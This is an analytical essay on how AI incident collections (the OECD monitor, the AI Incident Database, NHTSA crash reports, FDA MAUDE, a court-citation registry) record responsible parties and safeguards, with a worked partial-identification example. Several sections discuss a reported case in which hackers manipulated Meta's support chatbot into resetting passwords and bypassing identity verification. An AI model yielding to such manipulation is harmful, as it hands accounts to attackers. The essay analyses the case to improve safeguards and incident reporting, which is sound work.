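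About 1,000 AI-related events go through this process each day. The OECD gives two figures for how many are classified as incidents or hazards, around 10 and around 30.

The process runs daily on events from the previous one to four days, and the monitor adds new articles to an event for four days after it first appears. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to form a separate event. The software writes the summary and labels only once, when the event enters the monitor.

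This suits a monitor that follows the news in real time, but it is much less suited to studying failed safeguards. Journalists can usually identify a well-known company on the first day, while a regulator, a court or an independent engineer can take months to establish which check failed. By then the label is fixed, and the new information may create a second, unlinked entry. An analyst who includes both entries will count one incident twice, and only the later entry will contain the explanation.

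The OECD may have replaced the three language models since September 2025, and it has apparently changed the categories. The monitor's entry on the Meta case includes an explanation of why the event is an incident "rather than a hazard or complementary information", but the 2025 methodology has no category called complementary information. Differences in the monitor's numbers from one year to the next could therefore reflect changes in how it sorts events as well as changes in the events themselves. Comparisons with older entries have the same problem. The monitor used older machine learning techniques until November 2024, and the OECD was still relabelling the entries from that period with the new process when it published the methodology.

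### No field for the company

The entry, the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), has no developer field and no deployer field. Meta's name appears in the title and in the text, but the labels would be the same if the company were a small bank's software supplier that also happened to run a social network:

| Field | Label |
|---|---|
| AI principles | Privacy and data governance; robustness and digital security |
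| Industry | Media, social platforms and marketing |
| Affected stakeholders | Consumers; business |
| Harm types | Reputational; economic or property; human or fundamental rights |
| Business function | Citizen or customer service |
| AI system task | Interaction support or chatbots |

An analyst can use these labels to count chatbot incidents in customer service. To count Meta's incidents, they would have to search the text, which also finds articles that mention Meta for other reasons, such as a fake video posted on Facebook. The search won't distinguish a company that built a system from one that only hosted its output.

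The text is far more informative than the labels about what went wrong. According to the summary, hackers tricked the chatbot "into resetting passwords and bypassing identity verification". That sentence covers both the design choice and the safeguard, but neither can be recorded in any of the six fields. The closest label, "Customer service", separates the assistant from chatbots that write essays or act as companions, but it doesn't separate a customer-service chatbot that answers questions from one that can change accounts.

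More than two-thirds of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues merged came from the OECD monitor alone, and nobody had assigned those incidents a developer or deployer before the researchers did.

### Merging the three collections

The researchers first combined records that shared an article or an AI Incident Database number, treating them as one incident. For the rest, a program grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and a language model judged which ones described the same incident. The model was instructed to keep records separate in uncertain cases, because a wrong match erases an incident while a missed match leaves a duplicate. The total of 9,001 is therefore more likely to include duplicates than to combine separate incidents. For example, an OECD entry about a lawsuit filed a year after the harm could be counted as a separate incident,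 although the study's rules treat later lawsuits as part of the original one.

They also had a language model screen the OECD events again to check whether harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. By November 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly three times the 6,129 incidents in the merged data that came only from the monitor. The rest include hazards, duplicates, events that failed the screen and cases that the other two collections already covered. They did not screen records from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, because human editors had selected them. AIAAIC also collects controversies, so some entries in the merged data may involve no harm.

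Even the date of an incident depends on the source. In the merged data, the Meta case is dated 17 April 2026, when the takeovers began. The AI Incident Database gives 31 May, which its editors call an approximation, and the OECD gives 1 June. Across all incidents with both kinds of date, the AI Incident Database's date came a median of 117 days after the harm started. Checking whether a product change came before a harm requires the date the harm started. Meta's assistant was at most seven weeks old when the takeovers began, but about two to three months old on the dates in the two databases. The choice of date also affects what counts as a response. The study treats Meta's 30 April securities filing as its first after the incident, although the press only reported the takeovers about a month later.

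### Who counts as an actor under the EU AI Act?

Once the records were merged, the language model could identify the parties again, this time by their roles under the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, and a deployer uses the system "under its authority". Allmendinger and colleagues added a third role, the upstream provider, for whoever supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. If a language model inside AskBank was at fault, its maker would be recorded as the upstream provider, separately from AskBank's supplier.

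The coder also records how much the sources reveal about each party. A party can be "named", "described" (such as "a US regional bank") or "unknown", and a private user gets the separate label "personal use". These labels remove some of the ambiguity of a blank field, which could mean that a party was not identified or that there was none. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, for instance, Google was the provider and there was no deployer, because the student was using the chatbot privately. When a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018 and put 24 workers in hospital, Amazon was the deployer and the provider was unknown, because the coverage did not name the robot's maker, which a researcher could still try to identify.

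The rules can classify people who expose a problem as deployers. In 2020 a study by Stanford researchers found that speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made nearly twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. The merged data list the five companies as providers and the researchers as the deployer, because anyone who tests a product already on the market counts as one. A table of deployers would therefore include the researchers alongside companies whose use of a system injured someone.

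In the merged data, Meta is both provider and deployer of the support assistant. The hackers are neither, because although they typed the requests, the assistant was operating under Meta's authority when it changed the accounts. The coding rules have a separate field for misuse, with the options "deployer", "user" and "third party". The hackers belong under "third party", which covers attackers who exploit someone else's system.

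Attackers can still be deployers under these rules if the AI is their own tool. Someone who uses a voice generator to scam people for money is a deployer, while someone who makes a single fake nude picture out of spite falls under "personal use". The coder therefore has to judge the person's motives and how organised they were, often from a short news article.

### How often did the coders agree?

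Two language models did the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a fixed sample of 10%. For each label, the model had to copy a passage from the record or an article that supported it, and a label without a matching passage was void. Over three runs, the two models reached these levels of agreement:

| Label | Kappa between the two models |
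|---|---|
| Provider | 0.86–0.92 |
| Deployer | 0.66–0.84 |
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Type of harmed party | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm first arose | 0.73–0.80 |

On a commonly used scale, these values run from "substantial" to "almost perfect" agreement, but the deployer label has the lowest value and the widest range. Most of the difference is probably because the provider's name is often on the product, whereas identifying the deployer requires judgments about authority, private use and organised crime. If someone repeated the coding, a finding about deployers would therefore be more likely to change than a finding about providers.

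Agreement between these two models is weaker evidence than the same agreement between two people who trained separately. Anthropic built both models, and they read the same articles under the same instructions, so they may well make the same mistakes. The study also compared Opus with a human coder on 100 incidents and found a kappa of 0.92. That is reassuring about the coding as a whole, but the figure covers all the labels together, so strong agreement on the type of risk could hide weaker agreement on deployers.

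The researchers settled disagreements between the two models by hand, but this could correct labels only in the sample that both had coded. For roughly 8,100 of the 9,001 incidents, Opus alone identified the deployer.

If an article names the wrong company, the requirement to copy a supporting passage won't correct the mistake, but it makes the label easier to check than a name alone in a table. Someone who doubts the label can read the passage and look for a better source.

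### Misuse with nobody named

The most common category in the merged data, "malicious actors and misuse", contains 3,828 incidents, or 43% of the total, including fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named actor in 1,706 of them, about 45%. This fits Richards and colleagues' finding that most incidents in the AI Incident Database with an unknown developer and deployer involved deepfakes. The victim of a fake video call, for example, may never learn who made the call or which product generated the face.

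The entry "scammers" fills the deployer field in the AI Incident Database but counts as unknown in the merged data. The same article can therefore produce a complete record in one dataset and a missing actor in the other.

The gap also distorts any analysis that starts from company names. To compare incidents with securities filings, the researchers could keep only incidents where a provider or deployer filed with the US regulator both before and after the incident. In the resulting sample of 1,901, misuse fell from 43% to 8% of incidents, and failures and limitations in AI systems rose from 13% to 30%. Part of the shift comes from excluding private companies such as OpenAI, which don't file with the regulator, but the researchers attribute the fall in misuse to excluding incidents with no named actor. A ranking of companies based on such a sample would underrepresent fraud and give too much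 weight to crashes and wrong answers.

A missing provider name also limits what the records can show about safeguards. Suppose a hundred scams use cloned voices, and the police never find out which voice generators the scammers used. Some generators may require proof that the speaker consented, while others accept any recording. The records can't show whether the consent check makes a difference, because nobody knows which kind of generator each scam used. A better definition of "provider" would not help, nor would perfect agreement between coders that the provider is unknown.

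### What each label would lead Meta to fix

With Meta's assistant, the names are known and the schemes still point to different repairs. The labels in this table are all defensible:

| Label | Source | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer: hackers | AI Incident Database | Find and block the attackers |
| Deployer: Meta | AI Incident Database; Allmendinger and colleagues | Change how Meta runs account recovery |
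| Implicated system: automated account recovery systems | AI Incident Database | Review other software that can hand over an account |
| Task: interaction support or chatbots | OECD | Make chatbots harder to trick |
| Risk: security vulnerabilities and attacks | Allmendinger and colleagues | Test the assistant against malicious requests |

Blocking the attackers would do little to stop others from trying the same attack. Listing Meta as the deployer directs attention to the party that could change the system, which is a good reason to record attackers in a separate field. But Meta is also listed as the provider, so readers can't tell from those two fields whether the fault lay in the assistant itself or in the powers Meta gave it.

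Those two faults need different fixes. If the assistant had instructions to check people's identity and the hackers talked it out of them, Meta could train it to resist such requests, or move the check into ordinary software that no conversation can override. If there was no check, making the assistant more suspicious would not add one. The OECD's summary refers to "bypassing identity verification", which suggests that a check existed. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot to reset the password* argues that the assistant did not verify who was asking, which a human agent would have done. The labels in every scheme fit both accounts, so they don't show whether a safeguard failed or was absent.

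The comparison with human agents is also uncertain, because impostors can deceive people in call centres too, and a fair test would need the number of requests that each kind of agent handled. The coding rules of Allmendinger and colleagues include a field for whether a person reviewed the system's action before it took effect. Probably nobody reviewed the actions of Meta's assistant, which suggests that requiring human approval for email address changes is a possible fix. The field doesn't show whether that would work better than sending a code to the old address.

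A Meta spokesperson said on a Monday that the company had already fixed the issue. On the Tuesday, according to The Next Web, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels where the method had circulated claimed it still worked. The AI Incident Database's description ends with Meta's statement that it had resolved the issue. In the OECD's explanation, the remedy is under way. Neither includes what Meta changed, so another company with a similar assistant would not know what to copy.

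## How do registries for single sectors assign responsibility?

A sector registry is an incident collection limited to one field. Its main advantage is that a regulator can order companies to report, whereas editors who work from the news can't make Meta explain what it changed. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the road safety regulator and certain failures of medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A third registry, compiled by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, covers invented citations in court filings. Charlotin has no legal power to demand reports, but he works from court decisions, in which a judge has usually already looked into what happened.

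| | Road vehicles | Medical devices | Court filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | Companies named in an order | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals by law; others by choice | Charlotin, from court decisions |
| Who appears in the record | The reporting company | The manufacturer | The case, the court and the type of party that used AI |
| How it identifies the system | Make, model and automation version | Brand, model and product code | The AI tool, where known |
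| How it describes the harmed party | What the vehicle hit and the worst injury | Patient-problem code | No separate field |
| What the public can't see | Version and narrative, if the company claims confidentiality | Patients' identities and usually the hospital's | Anything the court didn't establish |

### Which crashes must companies report?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected these crash reports since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. The order applies only to the companies it names, including vehicle makers, suppliers of automation software and operators of automated fleets. There were 106 such companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). A company that fails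 to report fully and truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The order separates two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system controls steering and speed together, but the human driver must stay fully engaged. The version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to car owners is a Level 2 system, despite its name.

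For both kinds of system, a company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, a crash also qualifies if any vehicle needed a tow. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

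A robotaxi that backs into a pole at walking pace will therefore appear in the data, but a private car that does the same with driver assistance on usually won't. NHTSA expects about 5,425 new crash reports a year on automated driving and 3,704 on Level 2 systems, even though millions of cars have Level 2 systems. These totals can't show which type of system is safer. Some companies also put their systems in the wrong category under earlier versions of the order, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes an effort to correct this.

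A company can report only the crashes it learns about. Automated vehicles tend to have advanced sensors and data links, so their operators usually hear of a crash quickly. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some can't send crash data to the manufacturer. If the owner never contacts the manufacturer, or doesn't mention that the driver-assistance system was on, the crash may never enter the data. A manufacturer with better data links can therefore appear to have more crashes.

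Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found numerous reports of crashes that happened several months or more earlier, and the agency opened an audit.

### Whom do the crash reports name?

The company that files a report may not have contributed to the crash. It may have built the car, supplied the software or operated the fleet. Under the 2025 amendment, usually only one of the companies involved has to report, unless another has different information.

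NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields of the previous form, which had a separate entry for the company operating the vehicle. Another field gave the type of driver: a consumer, a commercial or test operator in the car, a remote operator, or none. These fields are clearer than the AI Incident Database's deployer field, which groups private users with companies.

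Companies filled in the driver field in different ways. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo enters "None" for driverless operation, while its former competitor Cruise always entered a remote operator. Selecting "None" to find driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Including remote operators adds 120 incidents, all from other companies. Because Cruise filled in the field differently, a comparison of driverless cars with human drivers can end up covering almost only Waymo's cars.

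The reports describe harmed parties without naming them. One field gives the type of vehicle, person or object that the car collided with, and another gives the worst injury anyone suffered in the crash, but neither shows who was injured. In July 2025 an SUV hit a Tesla robotaxi from behind, and Tesla's safety monitor in the robotaxi later reported pain and sought medical attention. A reader who saw only "SUV" and "minor injury" might think the injured person was in the SUV.

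### How often do companies withhold the version and the narrative?

From 2023, the form had separate fields for the versions of the whole system, its hardware and its software. The current order refers to a single "automation feature version", which may be a trade name or some other designator. A trade name may identify the product but not its version, like "AskBank" without the "3.2".

Some companies give more detail. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) matched 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 to three software versions. A general database would not usually allow this, but comparing the versions would also require the number of miles each one drove.

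Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the driving system's version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system was designed for). NHTSA sees the full report but withholds these fields from the public until its chief counsel rules on the request. It also removes details that could identify people, such as the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

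For Level 2 systems, the public usually can't read the narrative. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026 by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, attributes about 85% of the reports to Tesla, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its reports and the system version in virtually all of them. Its redactions alone therefore hide both fields in roughly 85% of all Level 2 reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives.

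For automated driving, by contrast, Jang assembled 2,668 separate incidents from reports up to August 2026, and only 15 had a narrative too short to use. The law and the confidentiality rules are the same for both kinds of system, so the difference comes mostly from one company's choices.

Tesla used to withhold its automated-driving narratives too, arguing that competitors could use them to assess its progress. By May 2026 it had released all 17. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces them. In seven, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving. In eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a metal chain, a trailer hitch or an electrical pole. Of the other two, one involved a dog and the other a car reversing the wrong way.

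Two of the eight collisions with stationary objects happened after a remote operator had taken over. One operator drove the car up a curb and into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade. Presumably both crashes were reportable as automated driving because the system had been on in the 30 seconds before each crash. Preventing such crashes would require changing how remote operators work, but without the narratives they are indistinguishable from crashes caused by the automated system.

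Even heavily redacted reports can contain facts missing from the news. Electrek matched the remaining fields, such as the city, month and speed, to local news and found nine fatal crashes in which Tesla had reported that driver assistance was on, which none of the public accounts had mentioned. In one case, the police had not publicly identified the car as a Tesla. A database built from news articles would have had no reason to include these crashes. But the reports don't prove that the system caused any of them, because a crash qualifies for reporting if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

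### Perception error or failure of driver monitoring?

A perception error occurs when a driving system fails to detect something on the road or mistakes it for something else. Driver monitoring is a safeguard that checks whether the driver is paying attention and warns them if not. Perception and driver monitoring can both fail in the same crash, but they need different repairs.

One of Electrek's nine cases shows how little the public data helps to separate them. A Tesla in New Jersey went through a stop sign and killed the 82-year-old driver of another car. Tesla reported that driver assistance was on and gave a speed of 4 mph. Electrek interprets this as a rolling stop, where a car slows down for a sign but doesn't halt.

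If that's right, the car may have detected the sign and gone ahead anyway, which would be a bad decision rather than a perception error. Or it may have detected the sign and missed the other car. The driver may have been looking at a phone while the monitoring system gave no warning, or may have been watching the road and reacted too late. All of these explanations fit the fields that Tesla left public.

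The current order lists nine items that a company must update in a five-day report if it receives new information, including the injury, the damage, the vehicle's movement before the crash and the types of data available. The list doesn't include what the sensors detected or whether the driver was paying attention, so these are recorded only if a company chooses to describe them in the narrative. Driverless cars have no driver to monitor, but a report may still not show whether the car failed to detect an obstacle or misjudged how to avoid it. In its narrative about the metal chain, Tesla wrote only that the car "made contact" with it.

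Publishing every narrative would be of limited help, because companies write the narratives and often leave out facts they report elsewhere on the form. Jang found that the narrative didn't mention the airbag in at least 20 of 112 automated-driving incidents with an airbag deployment. At least 237 of 512 narratives about crashes with a named police agency didn't mention the police.

The wording of a narrative can also affect who seems to have caused the collision. Jang used a language model to determine from the narratives which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the damage fields indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model classified it that way in only seven. The model was instructed to consider only where the vehicles touched, yet its answers seem to reflect the company's account of events.

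*SAVeD* (2025) argues that written crash reports often omit specific perception failures and measurements such as the time left before a collision. It offers a collection of social media videos of crashes and near misses involving cars with driver assistance. Video can show that a car didn't slow down for an obstacle in plain view, but not whether the software detected the obstacle. A camera facing the road also won't show where the driver was looking.

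Better evidence may exist for many of these cases. Tesla reported that it holds video of several of the fatal crashes, and in one case also data from the car's event recorder. In Paeth and colleagues' terms, this evidence is unavailable to the public but not unattainable.

NHTSA can demand further information when it investigates. In an investigation of possible traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving, it is assessing whether the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it gives drivers clear and timely enough warnings of its next action. The second question concerns supervision, though not driver monitoring as such. NHTSA had identified 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 reports under its crash-reporting order that might relate to the problem. The crash reports helped NHTSA decide what to investigate, but it will have to answer both questions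 through the investigation itself.

### What the crash codes can show

The vehicle data are much better at describing how vehicles collided. Jang compared crashes of automated vehicles without an onboard driver with a national sample of human drivers' crashes from 2021 to 2024. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of the automated vehicles' total, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. Crashes where one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a smaller share, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into automated vehicles about eight times as often as the reverse.

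Jang didn't need mileage data to compare the types of crash, only to compare how often crashes happened, which the study didn't do. But a low share of one type doesn't mean a low rate. If other drivers hit robotaxis from behind unusually often, single-vehicle crashes will make up a smaller share of the total even if robotaxis hit as many poles per mile as human drivers do.

A tow can mean different things for automated vehicles and the vehicles they collide with. In the full data, Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 after which the other vehicle was. Damage alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since the automated vehicle was disproportionately the one standing still when the other hit it. Operators collect automated vehicles that can't resume driving on their own, even when the damage is light. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious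 crash would therefore make automated vehicles look worse than they are.

Calculating crash rates requires mileage, which the order doesn't collect. Waymo publishes its mileage, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* used it to estimate that the 648 crashes happened over about 116 million miles, or 5.6 crashes per million miles. The estimated rate was 2.9 in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. The difference may be overstated because the study divided recent mileage between the cities according to their shares of all the miles Waymo had ever driven, which probably underestimates recent driving in Austin, where the service is newer.

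### Medical devices

The FDA's database is called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Under the FDA's medical device reporting regulation, a manufacturer must file a report if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals and other facilities must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must also report serious injuries, usually to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

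Under the regulation, a report is not an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused the event. So a manufacturer's name in MAUDE, like a developer's name in the AI Incident Database, is at most an allegation of causal responsibility.

A MAUDE report can identify a device by manufacturer, brand, model and a three-letter product code. The product code denotes a narrow class of technology. QAS, for example, covers software that checks medical scans for urgent findings and alerts a specialist. But the code for general radiology image processing includes products with and without AI, so a researcher who wants only AI devices has to match the reports to the FDA's separate list of them.

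Device-problem codes describe the malfunction, such as an incorrect result or a software problem, and patient-problem codes describe the effect on the patient. If a program missed a stroke on a brain scan and treatment started late, the two codes could separate the wrong result from the injury that followed, which few general databases do. They wouldn't show whether the program had been trained on too few scans of this kind, or whether the hospital had told its radiologists to wait for an alert before looking at the scan.

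The hospital's role is especially hard to study because US law, with a few exceptions, bars the FDA from disclosing which facility filed a report. MAUDE therefore names the developer but not the hospital, which is the most common kind of deployer. This secrecy probably encourages hospitals to report, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a product fails more often in hospitals that configure it a particular way.

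*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this system works for AI. It covers reports on roughly 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concludes that the system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. One difficulty is that an AI device can become less accurate when its patients start to differ from those in its training data. No single event marks the failure, and each wrong result may look like an ordinary mistake and go unreported, so a low number of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe.

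### Court filings

Charlotin's database collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had invented. Its columns include the party that used AI, the tool, the nature of the error, the outcome and any fine. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. In the database's terms, the party is a lawyer, the tool is ChatGPT and the error is fabricated case law.

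The party field roughly corresponds to the deployer, and it separates lawyers from people who represent themselves. The registry has no field for the developer, though the tool's name often reveals it. In many cases nobody told the court which tool they had used, or the judge only inferred that AI was involved, so a count by tool would have the same weakness as the AI Incident Database's counts by developer. The registry also has no field for the harmed party, which could be the client, the opponent who had to look for a case that doesn't exist, or the court.

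The codes for the type of error are the most useful part for anyone designing a safeguard, because they distinguish between invented cases, false quotations, and real cases that the filing misrepresents. Software that looks up every citation in a legal database would catch most invented cases, but it wouldn't catch a real case cited for something the court never decided. Someone has to read the case to catch that error. If misrepresented cases became more common while invented ones became rarer, it might mean that lawyers had started to check whether the cases they cite exist, but not what the courts decided in them.

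The sanction is less informative about the AI error, because a larger fine may reflect how a lawyer behaved after being caught. In *Mata*, the judge objected both to the original filing and to the lawyers' continued defence of the invented cases. The database can't include fabrications that no court noticed, and courts that check citations carefully will produce more entries.

### Does a narrower scope bring finer codes?

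A registry for a single sector can record the event itself in more detail than a general database can. For example, a database of car crashes can include a field for which part of the car made contact, which would be of little use in a general database. Narrow registries can also have better sources, because the law can compel the company that holds the data to report.

Registries for single sectors don't necessarily code causes in finer detail. Charlotin's error types correspond fairly well to different safeguards, even though one person compiles the database and can't demand information. NHTSA can demand it, but its data don't distinguish a perception error from a failure of driver monitoring. This may be because anyone can look up a citation and see what is wrong with it, whereas a perception error is hidden in a car's logs. Unlike the Agent Incident Registry, none of the three registries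 seems to have a field for the controls in place at the time of the incident.

NHTSA's choices also reflect how it intends to use the data. In its May 2026 notice, it described the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare technologies. It rejected proposals to collect fleet mileage, and said that requiring reports of near misses and successful automated interventions would increase the burden on companies. This is sensible for an agency that can ask a company for more information whenever it sees a worrying pattern. Researchers can't do that, and successful safeguards are as hard for them to find in NHTSA's data as in the AI Incident Database. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly considers the order valuable for monitoring but insufficient for comparing risk.

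Sector registries also leave gaps between them. The theft from the bank's customer would not appear in any of the three, even though an identity check plainly failed. If the same language model gave bad advice in a hospital and invented a case for a lawyer, the two incidents would be recorded in separate registries with incompatible codes, if at all.

### A proposal for telecommunications

Telecommunications does not yet have its own AI incident registry. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose that India require reporting of high-risk AI failures and have an existing government body collect the data. India has over a billion telecoms subscribers but no general AI law. Its current rules cover cyberattacks and data breaches, so they may not cover AI failures that involve neither.

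Agarwal and Nene give the example of an AI spam filter that blocks legitimate calls. People can't reach each other, even though nobody has broken into the network or stolen data. A network could also give some customers worse service because of a biased algorithm, or gradually become less efficient as conditions change. The EU AI Act might not cover these cases, since one part of its definition only counts a disruption of critical infrastructure if it is "serious and irreversible". Agarwal and Nene also consider general databases such as AIAAIC too coarse for telecoms networks, and telecoms companies are reluctant to disclose failures voluntarily.

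The proposed definition covers any event in which an AI system in a telecoms network leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes: disruption or degradation of the service; unauthorised access to or misuse of network resources or data; harm to people, property or the environment; or "the introduction of bias, vulnerabilities, or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes".

The last of these is very broad, because spam filters make mistakes every day and some of them are unpredictable. If every wrongly blocked call counted as an incident, companies would have to file enormous numbers of reports, but if they set their own thresholds, their totals wouldn't be comparable. NHTSA has avoided some of this trouble by using thresholds that leave little room for interpretation, such as an airbag deployment. A telecoms regulator could, for example, require a report whenever a filter wrongly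 blocks more than a set number of calls in a day.

Telecoms could have an advantage over the other sectors because a network operator can probably count the calls its filter examined as well as those it blocked. The number examined would provide the measure of exposure that NHTSA doesn't collect. If the registry required that number along with the filter's version and settings, outsiders could compare the rate of wrongly blocked calls before and after an update. But the operator would first have to find out which blocked calls were legitimate, and the people whose calls never arrived may not know there is anything to report.

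## What is lost when incidents are grouped by type of technology?

A telecoms operator that counted wrongly blocked calls for each version of its filter could compare the versions. Nobody can divide a count of incidents labelled "spam filters" or "chatbots" in that way, which is the basis of the claim that broad labels hide which designs and safeguards fail. Sidhu and colleagues raise a similar worry as an open question: can a set of categories cover every incident without overlaps and not become "too coarse to be informative"? Written out in full, the claim has four premises and a conclusion:

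1. Systems in the same technology class differ in their design choices and safeguards.
2. Some of these differences affect how often the systems cause harm.
3. Incident records identify only the class.
4. A count can't separate records that have the same label.
5. Therefore, nobody can learn from the records which design choices or safeguards fail.

Systems in the same class can differ in what they are able to do. Meta's support assistant could reset passwords, while many other chatbots have no access to any account. Such differences plausibly affect how often harm occurs, but the effect of each one needs evidence. If chatbots that can change accounts caused no more harm than those that can't, grouping them together would hide no difference in safety. A researcher who has only the number of incidents in each class can't tell whether this is true.

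The AI Incident Database usually names the product, and the OECD monitor's summaries can mention a safeguard, so it is only partly true that records identify just the type of technology. That claim is strongest when applied only to counts of labels.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, banks run 1,000 customer-support chatbots. Half can change a customer's account details themselves (design A), and the other 500 have to hand such requests over to a person (design B). Over a year, 120 of the 1,000 chatbots have one incident each, and the rest have none.

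If the records have only the label "chatbots", a researcher can work out an overall incident rate of 12%. To compare the designs, they would need to know how many of the 120 incidents involved each one:

difference in incident rate = (A incidents / 500) − (B incidents / 500)

If all 120 incidents involved design A, its rate would be 24% and design B's would be zero, a difference of +24 percentage points. If all 120 involved design B, the difference would be −24 points. Every split in between fits the records equally well. The researcher can therefore rule out a difference of, say, 30 points, but can't tell which design has more incidents.

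Now suppose the database adds a field for the design, and coders fill it in for every record. Design A was involved in 100 incidents and design B in 20, giving rates of 20% and 4%, a difference of 16 percentage points. The chatbots and incidents are the same as before, but the added field makes the difference visible.

To isolate the effect of the labels, the example assumes that the researcher knows the number of deployments of each design.

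### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Economists call this approach partial identification. The researcher works out every value that fits the data, and the smallest and largest are the bounds. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces the current research programme to work that the economist Charles Manski began in 1989, though other researchers had calculated bounds decades earlier.

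In one of Manski's examples, a researcher interviews a random sample of people who are homeless and wants to know what share will have a home six months later, but by then can't find everyone. Counting all the missing people as homeless gives the lower bound, and counting them all as having a home gives the upper bound. The distance between the bounds is the share of people who are missing, so if the researcher can't find 30% of the sample, the answer is uncertain by 30 percentage points.

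The chatbot example is also a case of ecological inference, the older problem of learning about individuals from group totals. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, treat it as a form of partial identification and reproduce an early example that Duncan and Davis published in 1953. Of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940, 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were nonwhite. Even if every nonwhite woman had worked in domestic service, the remaining 6,073 domestic workers must have been white. The totals therefore put the share of white women in domestic service between 1.6% and 8.8%, but for nonwhite women they allow anything from 0% to 100%.

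The same thing happens with chatbots if one design is rare. With 100 deployments of design A, 900 of design B and again 120 incidents, design B's rate must be between 2.2% and 13.3%, but design A's could be anything from 0% to 100%. New design choices are usually rare at first, so class totals are least informative about them early on, when a warning would be most useful.

Collecting more incidents with the same labels doesn't help rank the two designs. If the database covered 10,000 chatbots and 1,200 incidents, the difference in incident rates between two equally common designs could still be anywhere from −24 to +24 percentage points. Cho and Manski explain the same problem with votes, where each extra precinct adds one known total but two unknown rates. More generally, Molinari notes that bounds like these don't narrow as the sample grows, only when researchers collect better data or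 add assumptions.

### When only some records name the design

In a real database, a new design field would probably be filled in for only some records. Suppose it is filled in for 48 of the 120 incidents (40%), with 40 involving design A and 8 involving design B, the same proportion as in the full data. The other 72 incidents could have involved either design. If they all involved design B, the totals would be 40 for A and 80 for B, and design A's rate would be 8 points lower than design B's. If they all involved design A, the totals would be 112 for A and 8 for B, and design A's rate would be 20.8 points higher.

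| Share of incidents with the design recorded | Recorded incidents (A and B) | Possible difference in rate (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 0 | −24 to +24 points |
| 40% | 40 and 8 | −8 to +20.8 points |
| 60% | 60 and 12 | 0 to +19.2 points |
| 80% | 80 and 16 | +8 to +17.6 points |
| 100% | 100 and 20 | +16 points |

Coders have to fill in more than 60% of the records before it is certain that design A has the higher rate. At that point, design A accounts for more than half of all 120 incidents, even if every remaining one involved design B. The threshold depends on how far apart the two designs' incident counts are. If the full data had 80 incidents for design A and 40 for design B, coders would have to fill in more than 75%.

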